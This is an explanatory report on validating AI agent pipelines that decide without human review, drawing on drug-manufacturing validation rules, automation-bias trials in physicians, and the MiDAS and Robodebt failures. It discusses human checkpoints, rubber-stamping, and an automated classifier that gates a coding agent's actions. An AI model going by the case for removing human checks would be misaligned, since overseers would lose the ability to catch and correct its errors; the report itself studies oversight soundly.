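# Validating AI systems that decide without human review, and what pharmaceutical validation offers

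## Pipelines, human checkpoints and the meaning of validation

Validation is documented evidence that a system consistently does what its intended use requires. Drug manufacturers have had to produce such evidence for decades, first for their processes and equipment and later for their software. The same demand now arises for AI systems that take a case from its first input to a consequential decision without a person approving the steps in between.

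A pipeline is a chain of automated steps that turns an input into a decision or an action. Older pipelines follow fixed rules, such as one that blocks bank payments above a limit. Many newer ones contain agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that plan steps and use tools to reach a goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, uses a somewhat narrower definition, in which an agent usually has some independence in planning and deciding over several steps. Under either definition, the agent chooses some of its own steps, so two runs on the same case may consult different records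 in a different order. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its retrievals, tool calls, intermediate outputs and hand-offs.

A human checkpoint is a point where a person must approve the work before the pipeline can continue. IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the highest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval only at significant steps, and at the third, only at critical steps or failures. At the lowest, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

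### Process control in drug manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines; the wider term GxP also covers the rules for laboratories and clinical trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces GMP. Patients cannot tell by sight, smell or touch whether a tablet is safe or will work, and the manufacturer cannot test every tablet because testing destroys it. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of testing 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If a fault spoils a few hundred tablets in that batch, the sample will almost certainly miss it. The rules therefore cover production itself, requiring sound facilities, calibrated equipment, trained staff and reproducible processes. For the same reason, American law treats a drug made in breach of GMP as "adulterated" even when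 nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

A deviation is a recorded departure from a manufacturing procedure, and the manufacturer must classify and investigate it. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) lists triggers including contaminated raw material, test results outside specification and equipment malfunctions while a batch is in production.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an illustrative case from a pharmaceutical factory. While a batch is running, differential pressure in an isolator, the sealed enclosure that keeps a filling line sterile, falls to 8.2 millibar and stays below the 10 millibar minimum for six minutes. A monitoring agent flags the drop. Investigators trace it to a temporary imbalance in the ventilation and conclude that it did not affect the product. Eight hours after the alarm, the Qualified Person, who under European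 rules must certify a batch before release, signs the release decision. The site also opens a corrective action to retune the ventilation. An inspector may ask six months later who released the batch and on what evidence.

European and international quality rules also divide the work between people. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* points out that the person who investigates a deviation may not approve the resulting corrective action.

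### Verification, validation and intended use

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which covers medical-device software and software used to make devices, distinguishes between "verification" and "validation", terms that software engineers often use interchangeably. Verification means checking that the output of a development phase meets the requirements for that phase. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that the specifications fit the users' needs and intended uses and that the software can meet them consistently.

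Suppose a developer builds a program that labels deviation reports by risk. The developer can verify that every report gets exactly one label and that the program logs each label with the time. These checks do not show that the labels are right often enough for a manufacturer to act on them without reading the reports. The program can also pass every check against its specification and still be unfit for the site, for example if the specification omits reports from the packaging hall.

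Everything in validation therefore depends on the intended use, a written statement of what a system is for, on which inputs and within which limits. *Accelerating Decision Velocity* (Langer and Vuolo, 2026), an article for pharmaceutical engineers, adds that the statement should spell out what the system does not do. The FDA expects manufacturers to document the intended use even of software they buy ready-made, because such software may do much more than they need. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case. A model that sorts deviation reports can also write poems and computer code, but success at either is almost no evidence that it sorts reports well. A manufacturer can therefore validate only a particular system for a particular use, not the model in general.

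Validation continues after release. The FDA's 2011 guidance sets out three stages for validating manufacturing processes. The manufacturer first designs the process from what it learned in development, then shows that the process can reproduce its results at commercial scale, and then keeps checking it during routine production. Drug makers have a parallel discipline for software, called computerised-system validation (CSV).

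The FDA concedes that a developer cannot test forever and that it is "hard to know how much evidence is enough". In practice, the developer builds up a level of confidence, and the level required rises with the harm a failure could do.

Agents make it harder to decide what to examine, because a final answer can look plausible even when an earlier step went wrong. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a validation framework from a group that includes AstraZeneca and the research-services company IQVIA, describes a system that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component reads the study's requirements correctly, and another correctly fetches past enrolment figures. If the hand-off between them leaves out the hospitals' current capacity, the ranking will be misleading, but checking each component's output would not reveal the error. *VITAL* therefore validates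 the trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps the system takes, along with the final output. It applies the same standard to human review. Where a workflow relies on a reviewer as a control, the organisation has to show that this control works.

### Four arrangements called "no human in the loop"

People use the phrase "no human in the loop" for at least four different arrangements.

Some pipelines never had human review. For example, sending meeting reminders is among the more autonomous uses of agents in Anthropic's data, and people probably didn't approve each reminder before either. An organisation validating such a pipeline can't compare it with a reviewer's past performance.

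In other cases people do review the system's actions but approve nearly everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This figure alone does not show that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they do object when something seems worth reading. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, because a very low rate or very quick answers may mean that they are rubber-stamping, which puts an approval on file without protecting anyone.

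A third group of organisations has moved review to the end of the process. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. A person still decides whether to accept each change, but may never look at the steps that led to it.

Finally, human review may consist only of checking a sample of decisions afterwards. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company and one of IMDA's case studies, lets an agent resolve 60% of its internal IT requests, mostly tasks like password resets, without an engineer. Every two weeks a reviewer audits a cross-section of the agent's decisions, which by then have all taken effect. Dayos accepts this because the actions are reversible. For another 30% of requests an engineer must approve the fix, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security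 changes. Even in the automated group, the employee who asked for help confirms or rejects the proposed solution, a check that most pipelines lack.

This report covers decisions that take effect before anyone has looked at them. These include decisions from pipelines that never had a reviewer and from pipelines where people read only a sample later. Review at the end of a pipeline is still a human checkpoint, provided that somebody really examines the case. The reviewer an organisation proposes to remove may already be approving cases without examining them, which changes what the organisation stands to lose.

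### How far unreviewed operation has gone

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through the interface it sells to other companies. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, leaving 27% with no visible human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The 73% figure may be too high or too low. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. But a customer may review the work later in a system that Anthropic cannot observe. Each tool call is also only one step, so the data do not show how many whole decisions ran from start to finish without review. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test a result by running it, while checking a conclusion in medicine or law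 takes far more effort.

Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is a reasonable interpretation for a programmer sitting at a screen, but it offers little reassurance about a pipeline that nobody is watching.

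On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

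Organisations give up checkpoints partly because reviewers stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and describes it in people who must click "approve" all day. Another reason is the number of steps to review. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. IMDA likewise considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Organisations may also get more work done with fewer checkpoints. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, but the company is describing its own product, and keener programmers may be quicker to adopt auto mode.

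Langer and Vuolo argue that sorting deviations and releasing batches take so long in drug manufacturing because staff must gather evidence from separate systems and build a rationale that will survive an inspection. In the isolator case, the evidence was in four places, one of which was partly a printed paper file. They want AI agents to assemble the evidence and people to keep making every decision that affects quality, so a pipeline that closes deviations by itself goes further than they propose.

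### The deviation pipeline

The example used from here on is such a pipeline. It is invented, and so are all its figures. A drug manufacturer receives 10,000 deviation reports a year, about 40 every working day. Each report passes through five automated steps:

1. read the report;
2. retrieve the batch records;
3. classify the risk;
4. draft the corrective action;
5. close the case or escalate it to a person.

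Under the manufacturer's plan, nobody will see a case unless the pipeline escalates it.

Of the 10,000 reports a year, 200 (2%) are truly high-risk. Closing one of those as low-risk is the more serious error, because it may let a contaminated batch reach patients, while escalating a harmless report wastes an hour of somebody's time. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. A pipeline that closed every report as low-risk would be right 98% of the time and would miss all 200 high-risk reports.

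Such a miss would also be hard to notice. Suppose the report concerns a pressure drop like the one in the isolator, and the second step retrieves the record of the previous batch, which had finished an hour earlier. The classifier labels the case low-risk because, according to that record, no product was on the line. The fourth step drafts a sensible note about ventilation, and the fifth closes the file. Each step after the retrieval follows properly from the one before, and the file looks complete. The error may surface only through a patient's complaint or an inspector's question, if at all.

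The manufacturer can reduce the risk by restricting the pipeline's intended use. It might limit the pipeline to reports from certain production lines, require escalation whenever a batch record is missing, and forbid the pipeline to release a batch, but those limits would not have caught the wrong record. The pipeline also combines tasks that the rules for people keep separate, since one system investigates the deviation, proposes the remedy and closes the case.

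A quality specialist still reads each classification before the case can close, but the manufacturer would like to remove that checkpoint. What must it show before it can do so?

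## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

For validation purposes, the quality specialist who reviews each classification is another component of the deviation pipeline. The specialist reads a report and a proposed label, then approves or changes the label. The specialist is sometimes wrong, and the manufacturer can measure how often, as it would for the classifier. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, writes in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026) that companies are used to testing software but have much less experience proving that a human reviewer is consistent.

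### What the checkpoint does

The specialist's most obvious job is to catch errors by comparing the label with the report and changing the label if it doesn't fit. A better classifier or a second automated check could do some of this.

Reviewers also bring in context that the system lacks. A specialist may remember that a pressure gauge has read low since its last repair, or may ring the shift supervisor to ask. Gathering context was much of a compliance officer's job in Australia before the government automated the recovery of welfare overpayments in the scheme known as Robodebt. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues report in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that officers asked people for payslips and, if that failed, generally used legal powers to get payroll records from employers. The automated system left this task to the welfare recipients. Removing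 human reviewers means losing the context they gather, unless the automated system can put the same questions to the same people.

A reviewer can also stop the process. After three odd classifications in one morning, the specialist can refuse to sign and ask the site to switch the pipeline off. Without the checkpoint, only the pipeline's fifth step can send a case to a person, and it won't do so for a case that the classifier has wrongly marked as harmless. Even a reviewer's slowness limits how many people a faulty rule can reach. Australia's officers could investigate only about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, while the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

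Review may also deter carelessness, because shift staff who know a specialist will read their report have a reason to write it properly. But they might also leave the details for the specialist to sort out. The medical trials of AI advice did not measure either effect.

Lastly, corrections show the organisation what goes wrong. A specialist who keeps fixing the same mistake can tell the people who maintain the system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to pass on what they see, and a duty on managers to respond. Each correction also provides data on the classifier's accuracy. Once nobody reads the cases, the manufacturer stops learning which labels were wrong, unless it samples closed cases afterwards.

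### Physicians given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments on error-catching come from medicine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, from automation bias, the tendency to adopt it without checking independently. They explained both by how people divide limited attention.

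Training does not fully protect reviewers from flawed AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with clean advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them,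 the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened when CORA was wrong:

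| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions CORA got wrong, and in all 31 they had known the right answer before they saw CORA's. In the deviation pipeline, the specialist sees the proposed label from the start and may never form a separate opinion. The manufacturer could ask the specialist to classify each report before seeing the label, although that would take longer.

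Physicians were more likely to give up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one when they thought a citation supported CORA. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the citations did, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so harder questions in the second group may explain part of the difference. Still, the wrong batch record in the deviation pipeline would pose the same problem, because it is a genuine record in the file and supports the label "low-risk".

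People can also become less careful after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. However, the experimenters made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

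A large trial in lung pathology had a much better result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 of those, or one in ten, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, or nearly one in five. The pathologists resisted wrong predictions somewhat better, but the larger difference is that their AI was wrong about 2% of the time and CORA about 12%. The pathologists may also have found their AI's predictions easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably prevent this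 deference. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI recommendations.

None of this shows that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. It tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored a median of 76% and those without scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points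 above the physicians who worked without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also covers, AI assistance improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with the AI again did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

The dermatology figures fit this pattern. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians corrected 31 of its errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right.

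### A fault that showed only across months of results

In the trials, a careful reader could in principle have spotted each error. Bhandari describes a fault that was much harder to see when reviewing one case at a time. A European drug maker built an AI tool that read deviation reports, asked the person reporting a few questions, and proposed a risk classification and corrective action. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

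During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the results by site and found that the tool had always rated one site's deviations medium or low, although some should have been high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the misrated site did packaging. When a deviation lacked words from the training data, such as "sterile", the tool rated it low or medium. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it has not been trained on.

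Approvers can miss such a pattern because they see one report at a time, without a count by site. Suppose that one packaging site sends 1,000 of the deviation pipeline's 10,000 yearly reports, or about 20 a week, and that 2% of the site's reports are high-risk. The site would have no high-risk reports in two weeks out of three, so a week without a "high" label is little evidence of a fault. Over six months it should have about ten, and if the labels were right, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. A simple count of "high" labels by site would therefore reveal the fault.

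People found the fault by reviewing decisions that had already taken effect, which does not require a person to approve each decision beforehand. The review also needed someone who could read packaging reports and recognise that some deserved a higher label. Reviewers had approved every misclassified case, which gave false reassurance that the labels were right. Draft Annex 22, the proposed EU guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing, would let a manufacturer test a model less where a person makes the decision, but the manufacturer would then have to monitor that person's performance.

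### Fraud findings with and without staff in Michigan

Michigan offers a rare comparison between decisions made by a computer alone and decisions in which staff took part. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer had reported what she actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS found fraud without any human review. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, though a phone call might have settled the matter.

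Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those. The computer had opened the other 22,589 and then referred them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44% of those. An often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

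Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so we can't conclude that the investigators halved the error rate. In the second group, staff had been in contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). People who had moved or ignored the letters may have ended up mostly in the computer-only group, where a human reviewer would also have had less evidence.

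A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that reviewers reverse 90% of findings with weak evidence and 30% of those with strong evidence, whether or not an investigator was involved. If weak cases made up 92% of the computer-only group and 23% of the other group, the reversal rates would be 85% and 44%, matching Michigan's, even though the investigators had contributed nothing. The real mix is unknown, and the investigators may well have prevented many false accusations.

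A reversal is also not quite the same as an error. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The review covered only findings of fraud, so it could not count fraud that the system or staff had missed. It also left out 4,955 cases that had been through appeals.

The staff-assisted cases do show how review can fail. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the reasons for the 6,872 findings the agency had reversed partway through reviewing that group. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally spread a claimant's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter, which made people appear to have worked in weeks when they had not. Staff involvement had not prevented the use of this faulty rule, which the US Department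 of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after contacting the claimant and learning something new, so review did serve its context function, but years late.

### Robodebt and the missing baseline

Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. Entitlement to income support depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The Robodebt scheme divided those earnings evenly across the fortnights in the period. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months, averaging over the year gave them an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden income while on benefits and to owe money back.

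Compliance officers had also used averaging, but their guidelines allowed it only after they had tried every other way to get the real figures. According to the Royal Commission's overview, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the new design was meant to reduce human involvement and preferably avoid it altogether. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to apply averaging to a majority. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the system. In its report's chapter on automation, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating or notifying debts in this phase.

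Nobody could say how much the change had reduced accuracy. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that it had not. In public debate, people cited an "error rate" of 20%, but Glenn pointed out that this was the share of people who explained the discrepancy after getting a letter and turned out to owe nothing. That share had been similar under the manual process, and it left out anyone who never answered and received a wrong debt.

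The department could have started building a baseline from its own files. Officers had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, often with payroll records of fortnightly earnings. The department could have run the averaging rule on those cases and compared each result with the debt the officer had calculated. Because officers chose the highest-risk discrepancies, the sample would not have represented the roughly 867,000 cases in the plan, but it would have shown how far averages could differ from real earnings.

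Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information available to the system. The software could therefore pass verification but still fail validation, because averages did not establish what the law required the department to know. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" for this reason.

Human reviewers also made mistakes. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms H, told the department that she had left her job partway through the year, and she uploaded bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer reassessed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. A debt collector then demanded $5,874.53, but her debt eventually fell to zero.

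### "Reviewers are fallible, so removing them costs little"

Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt involved agents, but the same reasoning can tempt an organisation that wants to remove a checkpoint from an agent pipeline. It may assume that the reviewers miss so much that nobody will notice when they are gone.

Reviewers miss many errors, but how many depends on the task, how often the system is wrong and whether the reviewer forms an independent opinion. The manufacturer therefore can't use a miss rate from dermatology or pathology in place of the specialist's own. It could measure the specialist's rate by slipping reports with known wrong labels into the specialist's queue and counting how many come back corrected. It would have to remove the uncorrected ones before anyone acted on them.

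A reviewer who misses most errors can still be valuable. Suppose the classifier alone would mark 20 of the 200 high-risk reports as low-risk, and the specialist catches a third of those, as the physicians did with CORA's errors. About 13 of these errors get through with the specialist and 20 without, so removing the specialist would increase the most dangerous errors by half.

But the specialist can also introduce errors. If the specialist wrongly downgraded only 4% of the 180 high-risk reports that the classifier had labelled correctly, that would add about seven misses and cancel the gain. The manufacturer therefore has to know which overrides were right and whether they raised or lowered the risk label, not just how many there were. It could let the specialist raise a label alone but require a second person's agreement to lower one.

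The argument also assumes that catching errors is all a reviewer does. Michigan's agency overturned some findings only because somebody spoke to the claimant, which a more accurate classifier working from the same wage records could not have done. The deviation pipeline would need another way to obtain missing facts, and someone with the authority to switch it off.

Finally, the argument depends on the rest of the process staying the same once the reviewer has gone. In Australia, the number of cases soared after the reviewers were removed, and the department began to accept evidence that its officers had used only as a last resort. Something similar could happen at the drug manufacturer. While the specialist is there, they phone the author of a vague deviation report, who adds the missing detail. Test data from that period will contain the improved reports, but the pipeline on its own will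 have to work with the vague ones.

A fair comparison would run the pipeline with and without its specialist on the same reports, as they first arrive, and check both sets of results against correct labels settled by experts who have seen neither. The pipeline might do better alone, as the AI did in some of the medical trials. The specialist's errors would then be a good reason to remove the checkpoint, as long as the manufacturer had found another way to do the rest of the specialist's work.

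## How drug regulation let machines replace a human check

Drug regulators have been comparing machines with human checkers since the early 1980s. Under American GMP rules, each batch record must identify the people who performed, supervised or checked each significant step. As computers took over some of these steps, manufacturers asked the FDA how to fill in the record when a machine had taken a person's place.

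### The 1982 policy guide

The agency's answer is in the FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1987), a one-page policy guide that it had first issued in 1982. The purpose of the rule, the FDA reasoned, was to ensure that each step really happened as it should and that a record showed it. A computer might give as much assurance of this as a person, or more. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the identification rule for a computerised step if it did three things:

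1. document that the program controlling the steps contains adequate checks, and document how the program itself performs;
2. validate the program's performance;
3. record specific checks in the batch record at the first step, at any branching step and at the last step.

The FDA added a note about computers that check a step. The manufacturer must show that the computer "examines the same conditions that a human being would look for" and that its examination is at least as accurate as a human's.

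A machine can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Suppose a worker used to check a mixing tank by reading the thermometer and seeing whether the stirrer was turning. A computer connected only to a temperature sensor may read the temperature far more accurately, but it won't detect a stopped stirrer. If the stirrer fails once in two years, the computer could match the worker's results for months before anyone discovered that it wasn't checking the stirrer.

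### One person instead of two

Many GMP steps require two people. For example, one weighs an ingredient and the other checks the weight. In 2008 the FDA added paragraph (c) to its rule on automated equipment (eCFR, *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*). That paragraph lets equipment replace one of the two people if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". It applies to weighing and adding ingredients, calculating yields, cleaning equipment, and the significant steps in a batch record.

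The change was smaller than it looks because the FDA had already accepted the same arrangement in its commentary on the original 1978 rules. Bob McDowall, a consultant on laboratory computing, pointed this out in *The 2008 Update of US GMP* (LCGC Europe, 2008). Many companies had never read the commentary and were still using two people to check a machine.

Some manufacturers wanted the FDA to go much further, and the FDA's *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008) includes its replies to them. One commenter argued that validating the software was already an independent check, and more reliable than a person watching it run, so the person would only need to confirm that the equipment was still in its validated state. The FDA disagreed, because a system's validated status does not show how it performed on the batch in question.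 Computers can malfunction, lose critical information or cause serious production errors. The agency repeated its 1995 view that "no automated system exists that can completely substitute for human oversight and supervision".

However, the FDA softened the wording of the new paragraph. The earlier draft required a person to verify that the equipment performed the operations accurately, and some manufacturers feared that staff would have to redo every calculation by hand. Under the final wording, the person checks that the equipment worked properly rather than checking each result, and how often and how closely they check depends on the system. In a biotech process that adds ingredients continuously over a long period, nobody has to witness each addition. After an automatic cleaning cycle, someone might test the alarm, see how much cleaning agent the machine used, or analyse the rinse water.

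The FDA refused to let machines do all the checking. One commenter described a worker who adds an ingredient by hand while a barcode scanner confirms it is the right one. The FDA conceded that such a system might be possible, but replied that people must still verify the steps that automated systems perform. This did not really answer the commenter, whose example had a person performing the step and a machine checking it.

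Another commenter argued that the FDA already allowed automated checking, citing the 1982 guide's reference to steps "performed, supervised or checked by a computerized system". The agency replied that the guide only explained how to identify who or what had done a step, and that people still had responsibilities under it, such as recording the checks. The guide's wording partly supported the commenter, but after 2008 a manufacturer could hardly rely on it to remove people altogether.

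### Why the FDA left laboratory tests out

Laboratory tests also need two people, one to perform the test and another to review the records. Three commenters asked the FDA to treat automated tests like automated production steps, but the agency declined. It said that in a typical laboratory test, a person starts the test and checks that it uses the correct equipment and that the equipment works properly. Because the machine has not replaced the first person, a second person must still review the records.

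McDowall gave a different explanation in R&D World's *FDA GMP Update* (2008). He argued that a temperature or pressure reading from a production line is fixed, but people have to interpret laboratory data. In his LCGC Europe column, he used the example of chromatography, which separates a sample into its components. One chemist interprets the resulting data and a second confirms the interpretation.

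If more of the work were automated, so that a robot started the test and selected the equipment, the FDA's stated reason would no longer apply. McDowall's still would, because someone or something would have to interpret the result. Deciding whether a deviation is high-risk also requires interpretation, so by his reasoning it is closer to reading a chromatogram than to logging a temperature.

### Europe's rule against lowering quality or raising risk

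The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the EU GMP guide's annex on computerised systems, has a more general test. When a computerised system replaces a manual operation, product quality, process control and quality assurance must not get worse, and the overall risk of the process must not increase.

This covers more than the accuracy of the check. A program might make the same decisions as a reviewer and still increase the overall risk, for example if nobody could stop it quickly or if a single fault affected thousands of cases. In an earlier version, PIC/S (2007), an international network of medicines inspectorates, asked manufacturers to consider "the risk of losing aspects of the previous system" when operators became less involved. That warning applies directly to a reviewer who phones the shift supervisor, as the specialist in the deviation pipeline does.

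The European rules also allow a machine to check a person's work more readily than the American rules do. When someone enters critical data by hand, a second operator or "validated electronic means" may check the entry.

In a 2025 draft revision, PIC/S extends the rule against lowering quality or raising risk to cases where one computerised system replaces another. A manufacturer that upgraded its deviation pipeline would then have to compare the new version with the old one, even if no human reviewer remained. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafters had received about 2,900 comments and were still reviewing them in April 2026.

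### The Knapp test for inspecting injectable drugs

Neither the FDA's note nor Annex 11 explains how to measure whether a machine is as good as a person. Manufacturers of injectable drugs have a well-established method for doing this in one task, finding vials that contain visible particles. The method, usually called the Knapp test, comes from Knapp and Kushner's *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (1980). EU rules for sterile medicines require automated inspection to be "equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods", as quoted in PDA Letter, an industry magazine.

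The same inspector may reject a vial in the morning and pass it in the afternoon, because a particle has drifted behind the label or the inspector has blinked. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, notes that visual inspection is always probabilistic, whether a person or a machine does it. The Knapp test therefore gives each vial a detection probability, the share of inspections in which it is rejected.

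A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug maker LEO Pharma ran the test at a French factory. The company assembled a kit in which 10% of the units contained particles of glass, steel, plastic, fibre or the rubber from a syringe's piston seal, in several sizes. Five inspectors each examined the whole kit ten times, giving 50 results for every unit. The company then sorted the units into three zones:

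- acceptance zone: a detection probability below 30%;
- grey zone: from 30% up to 70%;
- reject zone: 70% or more.

Only the reject zone counts in the comparison. Its efficiency is the average detection probability of the units in it:

**reject-zone efficiency = sum of detection probabilities in the zone ÷ number of units in the zone**

The inspectors' results determine which units belong to the zone. The machine then inspects the kit, and its efficiency on those units must be at least as high as the inspectors'. The invented example below uses six vials, although a real kit needs many more.

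| Vial | Contents | Human rejections out of 50 | Zone | Machine rejections out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large glass particle | 50 (100%) | Reject | 50 (100%) |
| B | Steel particle | 46 (92%) | Reject | 48 (96%) |
| C | Fibre | 42 (84%) | Reject | 30 (60%) |
| D | Rubber particle | 36 (72%) | Reject | 49 (98%) |
| E | Small glass particle | 22 (44%) | Grey | 45 (90%) |
| F | Nothing | 1 (2%) | Acceptance | 4 (8%) |

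The inspectors' efficiency is (100 + 92 + 84 + 72) ÷ 4 = 87%. The machine's is (100 + 96 + 60 + 98) ÷ 4 = 88.5%, so it passes.

But the machine is much worse at finding the fibre. If a faulty filter shed similar fibres into 500 vials, inspectors would miss about 80 of them and the machine about 200. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide, recommends comparing detection rates separately for each category of defect. That would reveal the machine's weakness with fibres, as long as the kit contained enough of them.

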